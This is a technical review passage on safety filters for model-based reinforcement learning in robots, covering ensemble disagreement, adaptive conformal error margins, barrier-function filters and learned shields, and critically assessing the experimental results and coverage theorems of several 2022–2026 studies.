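The ensemble version of *SBSRL* protects the robot only if at least one of its five networks predicts the danger, and all five can miss it. A check is less likely to miss a danger if some of its evidence comes from outside these networks, such as the robot's latest measurements or a model that was not used to train the policy.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

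A safety check can use disagreement between networks both to rank situations by how unreliable the model is and to estimate how large its errors are. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tests both uses on RWM-U, a method that trains a policy for a four-legged robot in a learned model and lowers the reward where five networks disagree.

The ranking worked well, with a rank correlation between disagreement and error of 0.90 at 100 predicted steps, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the errors were much larger than the disagreement implied. Only 4.6% of the real values lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the 68% or so expected if the stated uncertainty were right.

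Part of this gap comes from the way RWM-U's code produces a rollout. After each step, it averages the five networks' predictions and passes the average to all five. The networks therefore start every step from the same point, so their differences can't build up. When Singh let each network continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. The networks also share the layers that process the robot's history, which limits how their predictions can differ. A larger weight on disagreement could correct a constant underestimate, but not one that changes with the number of steps. Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect on safety is unknown.

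World models that predict in a latent space can also be wrong when disagreement is low. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained Dreamer-type models on four simulated tasks and examined 50-step rollouts, including some that began in unfamiliar states. In a comparison model that predicts joint positions and speeds directly, rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable and disagreement was high. The latent rollouts instead drifted towards situations that were common in training, and disagreement then fell although the predictions no longer matched the real system. When those situations also had high rewards, the model overestimated the reward.

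When a robot is sliding towards the ledge, the model's predicted path might bend back to the middle of the floor, which the robot has crossed hundreds of times. AMBS uses a Dreamer-type model, but its 15-step rollouts leave less time for such drift. Berger and colleagues call their plots of the drift qualitative observations, and they did not measure safety violations.

Disagreement may also be less informative about unusual actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found that, in one family of latent models, disagreement had a rank correlation with prediction error of 0.678 in situations typical of the task policy, but only 0.027 in situations produced by random actions. An emergency swerve may be more like the random actions than the policy's typical ones.

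In the slippery-car test by Cao and Bansal, neither UNISafe nor ACoFi reacted in time to the zone where the car moved faster than in training. ACoFi's warning score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because its value estimates indicated that the car was getting safer. Meanwhile, the difference between the car's position as predicted by the world model and its position in the next image rose sharply.

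### Turning prediction errors into a safety margin

Cao and Bansal built a filter around that difference. It relies on a *safety value* for each latent state, which estimates how close the robot would come to failure if it did everything possible to stay safe from then on. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable. At each step, the filter works as follows:

1. It measures the distance between the latent state that the world model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new image.
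2. It stores this error and computes an error radius from all the errors so far.
3. The world model predicts the latent state that the policy's proposed action would lead to.
4. The filter searches the latent states within the radius of this prediction for the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is above a threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise, a safety policy takes over.

Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the robot beside the ledge proposes an action with a predicted safety value of 0.4. On a dry floor the radius is small and the lowest value within it is 0.35, so the action passes. On a wet floor the robot has been sliding farther than predicted, so the radius is larger. The lowest value within it is 0.1, so the safety policy brakes.

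Ordinary conformal prediction would compute the radius as a fixed percentile of past errors, such as the 80th. This works if new errors resemble old ones, but on a floor that suddenly turns slippery they don't. *Adaptive conformal inference* therefore adjusts the percentile after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ (α − missₜ)

Here α is the target miss rate, λ is a step size, and missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded its radius and 0 otherwise. The next radius is larger than roughly a fraction 1 − αₜ₊₁ of past errors.

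In the experiments, α was 0.2 and λ was 0.05, so a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04 and a step without a miss raises it by 0.01. Starting from 0.2, one miss moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile, and five misses in a row bring αₜ to zero, which makes the radius infinite. Four steps without a miss offset one miss, so the long-run miss rate settles near 20%.

An infinite radius would include latent states that correspond to nothing physical, so the filter also caps the radius. Cao and Bansal set the cap using 100 calibration trajectories. In about 95% of them, the error exceeded the cap at no more than 10% of steps. The filter starts with the radius at the cap and becomes less cautious only as it records small errors.

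### What the coverage theorem bounds

Theorem 1 limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the simulated robot arm, the share of such steps in an episode of T steps is at most

0.2 + 0.1 + 17/T

with a probability of at least 95%. The first term is the target miss rate, the second comes from the cap, and the third allows the adaptive rule time to settle. For an episode of 200 steps, the limit is 38.5%. The settings for the real arm were looser, and for the same length they give 53.5% with a probability of only 75%.

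The theorem does not limit how often the robot breaks a safety constraint. If a crossing takes 200 steps, ten of them beside the ledge, the error could exceed the radius at all ten and the miss rate would still be only 5%. Even when the radius covers the error, the learned safety value might be wrong about the states within that radius, or the safety policy might fail to brake in time. Cao and Bansal state that the filter reacts to errors and gives no formal safety guarantee.

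The cap also weakens the theorem in the situations the filter is meant for. The adaptive rule's bound holds for any sequence of errors, but it applies to the uncapped radius, which is sometimes infinite. The capped version holds only if the new trajectory resembles the calibration trajectories. If the cap is 2 and a slippery floor produces an error of 5 at every step, every error exceeds the radius the filter uses. The filter's interventions can also make the new trajectory differ from the calibration trajectories if the calibration data contain no recoveries.

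The measured error is also not entirely independent of the world model. The image is new evidence, but the encoder that interprets it is part of the same model. If the encoder fails to encode a puddle, the puddle will be missing from both the predicted and the inferred latent states, so the filter would detect it only once the robot began to slide.

### Results on simulated and real arms

The simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The task policy was trained on 600 simulated demonstrations, and the world model on 3,000 scripted trajectories, 1,286 of which ended in failure. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with UNISafe, ACoFi and the non-adaptive filter LatentSafe. With ordinary model errors, their filter had the fewest failures and completed tasks at a comparable rate.

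A further test made the model less reliable by changing the length of its time step or giving it images up to four steps old. The new filter completed the most tasks and failed much less often than LatentSafe and ACoFi. UNISafe had the fewest failures, but it often stalled because it treats unfamiliar states as unsafe. The new filter still left more tasks unfinished than it had before the changes. After an intervention, the task policy had to continue from a position it had never been trained to resume from.

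A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. For each of three conditions, the researchers replayed 20 recorded command sequences that had succeeded and 20 that had failed, testing each sequence with four filters for a total of 480 runs. In normal conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the recorded commands jerked the tomato out of the pan, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new filter prevented many. When the images were ten steps old, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the new one.

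The hardware test used recorded commands, which don't change when a filter intervenes, so it shows whether each filter acts in time but not whether the robot can finish its task afterwards. Searching for the worst safety value raised the computing time per step from about 18 to 40 milliseconds, which still fits between commands sent 15 times a second.

All these tests began after the world model, the safety value and the safety policy had finished training. If an agent refits its world model as it learns, the latent space changes, and an error of 2 before the refit might not mean the same as an error of 2 afterwards. The stored errors and the cap could then need replacing.

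### An error margin that updates during learning

In *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) apply adaptive conformal bounds while the model is still learning. Their method, SafeCARL, also uses the same learned dynamics for planning and the safety check. It works with physical states such as position and speed, so refitting the model doesn't change the scale of the errors.

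SafeCARL starts from an approximate physics model. After each episode, it fits a correction to the differences between the physics model's predictions and the measured states. The combined model has the *control-affine* form

next state = a(x) + B(x) u

where x is the current state and u is the command. The effect of a command can depend on the state, but in any given state, doubling the command doubles its effect.

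For each episode, the planner draws one plausible version of the correction at random, which encourages exploration. It simulates 500 command sequences with that version and proposes a command. The safety filter uses the average correction instead, and looks for the command closest to the proposed one that satisfies

h(predicted next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x) + S

The *barrier function* h is positive or zero inside the safe set and negative outside, and γ is 0.7. After every step, the filter records the error between the predicted and real values of h. The conformal margin S is a high percentile of these errors, and the adaptive rule adjusts which percentile is used. The adjustment formula matches Cao and Bansal's, although one sentence in the paper describes the opposite effect.

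Suppose h is the robot's distance from the ledge, currently 1 metre. Without a margin, the next step is allowed to bring the robot as close as 30 cm. With a margin S of 5 cm, the model must predict a distance of at least 35 cm after that step. A practical barrier function also has to include speed, because a fast robot can't stop immediately. Zhou and colleagues use functions of both distance and speed.

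Measuring errors on commands that the planner proposed and the filter let through has an advantage over testing the model on random actions, because it includes the effect of optimisation on which predictions the robot relies on. If the planner keeps finding commands for which the model is too optimistic, S grows.

Zhou and colleagues ran each version 100 times on two simulated systems. The table shows the share of runs in which the system never left the safe set during training.

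| System | Planner with no filter | Filter without error margin | Filter with error margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a pole | 0% | 19% | 100% |
| Quadrotor drone | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The last two columns differ only in the conformal margin. The margin greatly increased the number of safe runs, although the violations it prevented on the cart were small. Without it, the lowest value of h averaged −0.013, which for a cart at rest means less than 1% past its position limit.

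These results depend on a good deal of prior knowledge. The designer supplies the barrier function and a physics model with the right structure. For the cart, the physics model overstated the cart's mass by half and understated the pole's by half. For the drone, it understated the mass by a fifth and left out the wind. The robot also has to measure its full state, and all the tests were in simulation.

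Adaptive conformal inference does not support the theorem's claim that the safety condition holds at each step with a probability of at least 98%. It controls only the share of misses over a long period, and these misses could all happen beside the ledge. Using a single margin for all states adds to this problem. If only 1% of the recorded steps are near the ledge, large errors there may barely affect the 98th percentile.

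Even if the 98% probability held at each step, it would allow an average of four misses in 200 steps. Zhou and colleagues present their results as consistent with the 2% failure probability, but that figure is per step, while the table counts whole training runs. The experiments went much better than the bound requires, probably in part because the condition keeps 30% of the current distance in reserve, so a miss doesn't have to cause a violation.

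### A second model and held-out records

A designer can also keep the two uses apart by giving the safety check its own model. Wang and colleagues write that a model's value as an evaluator depends on whether it is independent enough of the system it evaluates and whether its simulations cover the conditions in which the system will operate. They also point out that a model can retain everything needed to predict reward and still lose a fact needed to choose safely. For example, wet wheels might hardly affect the robot's average crossing time but could determine whether it can brake at the ledge. A designer can focus a separate safety model on such facts.

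How much a second model helps depends on the data. In the earlier example of twenty shortcuts, splitting the records between two models would increase each model's error by about 40%. Even so, with one attempt, the risk of choosing an unacceptable shortcut would fall from 0.89 to about 0.19. Splitting the records would also cause more false alarms. A shortcut with an acceptable risk of 8% would pass both checks only 41% of the time, compared with 69% for a single model that uses all the records.

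This calculation assumes independent errors, but both models have to extrapolate wherever the robot has never driven, and they could make the same errors there. Different network designs might lead to different errors, but nothing ensures it. Using separate models removes the shared layers that Singh criticises, but it doesn't fill gaps in the data. The second model also needs its own training and adds computation to every check.

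None of the safety experiments by Cao and Bansal, Zhou and colleagues, or He and colleagues compares a shared model with two separate learned ones. He and colleagues came closest when they tested a shield with access to the real simulator, but that model was perfect as well as separate. A direct test would have to give the agent with a shared model and the agent with separate models the same number of steps in the real environment and the same kind of shield, then count the violations each shield let through.

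Holding out some records is a less demanding way to separate the safety check from the model. The agent trains one model on most of its data and uses the rest only to measure that model's errors. Singh tried this by rescaling RWM-U's disagreement separately for each prediction length, using nine episodes to choose the scale and a tenth episode to test it. On the published model, this restored the expected 68% coverage within one standard deviation but not the expected 95% within two, and the larger, rarer errors matter most for safety. The records may not have been held out, because nobody documented which data the published model was trained on. The evidence was mixed for models that had definitely not been trained on the test episodes.

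Checking long predictions takes a lot of held-out data. The 10,000 recorded steps in Singh's dataset contain only 20 separate trajectories of 400 steps, since overlapping ones don't count as independent evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a margin fails on at most 1% of such trajectories, a test would need about 300 of them with no failures, or 120,000 steps. If the agent keeps changing its policy until it passes the test, the held-out records gradually become part of the optimisation, and the agent needs new ones.

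### A small safety model from hand-chosen observations

A model used only for safety can leave out most of the environment. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example, in which an agent crosses slippery grids with pits. The agent learns its policy by *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action directly from experience, without an environment model. The shield uses a separate model.

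The designer chooses which observations matter for safety. In these grids, they are the terrain type and which neighbouring tiles contain pits. An algorithm arranges the recorded sequences of observations and actions in a tree, then merges branches whose later observations are statistically similar, producing a small model with transition probabilities. For each available action, the shield uses this model to calculate the chance of avoiding every pit for the next two steps. It blocks any action whose chance is less than 95% of the best action's. After every 1,000 episodes, the agent rebuilds the model and the shield from all its records.

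The choice of observations lets the agent learn more from each fall. If it slips into a pit on its right, the shield becomes more cautious on other tiles with the same terrain and a pit on the right. For the robot in the room, the observations could be floor type and distance from the edge. But the shield can't account for anything the designer leaves out of the observations, such as wet wheels.

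Tappler and colleagues tested 24 grids with 30 runs each. On the largest of the grids with walls, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all runs after about 18,000 episodes, while unshielded agents still did not after 30,000. The shield made little difference on small grids, and hardly any on grids of any size where the pits were further from the best path. The study compared shielded agents only with unshielded ones, so it doesn't show whether a separate model works better than a shared one.

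Training the policy outside the safety model removes one route for model exploitation. When this shield wrongly approves an action, the agent falls into a real pit and receives a reward of −100, rather than gaining imaginary reward from the mistake. The penalty makes the agent less likely to choose that action again, but this correction still requires real falls.

Shielded agents committed many safety violations early in training, because the first shield allows every action and later ones treat untried actions as harmless so that the agent can explore. On one medium-sized grid, the agents needed about 7,000 episodes before they began to reach the goal instead of falling into pits. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that the agent has to experience some violations before the shield can prevent others, and they propose treating untried actions as unsafe once training ends.

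### A policy without a model, under an independent filter

A filter that exists before the policy starts training can avoid those early falls. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such a filter need not reduce the reward the agent can eventually achieve. The theorem assumes a *perfect filter*, which blocks an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which some policy can keep it safe forever. It also assumes that every episode starts inside this set.

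The policy trains without an environment model and treats the filter as part of its surroundings. If the policy proposes speeding up beside the ledge and the filter brakes instead, the agent records the proposal together with the result of braking. That record would be wrong for a dynamics model, but it is correct for a policy that will always act through the same filter, because proposing to speed up there leads to braking.

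Unlike the task policy in AMBS, this policy can therefore learn that proposing the blocked action brings it no closer to the door. A perfect filter leaves the agent with exactly the outcomes of the safe actions, so the best filtered policy earns as much as the best policy that is always safe. The theorem also shows that an algorithm that would converge without the filter still converges with it if the algorithm's usual conditions hold, such as enough exploration.

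Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car, with five runs on each of two tasks. Both filters use a fallback policy that learned to avoid failure. One uses a learned estimate of whether a state is safe. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can come to a safe stop.

The simulating filter allowed no violations in any run. The filter based on a learned estimate allowed some, but fewer than constrained policy optimization or an unfiltered agent whose episodes ended after a violation. Both filtered agents earned at least as much reward as those two baselines. On a task where the car had to circle quickly inside a wall, the simulating filter also sped up learning, probably because the agent spent less time on unsafe attempts.

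The fallback policy needed 2 million steps of training in a simulator, whereas the comparison of task policies covered only 100,000 to 150,000 steps. The violation counts exclude any violations during the filter's own training. If the dynamics and the safety rule stay the same, the designer can reuse the filter for other tasks without training it again.

The zero-violation result also depends on the simulated futures matching what the car does, which is possible when the car exists only in simulation. For a physical robot, engineers would have to supply a simulator that models braking at the ledge accurately enough. If they set the friction too high, the filter would allow speeds at which the robot can't stop in time, regardless of how the policy was trained.
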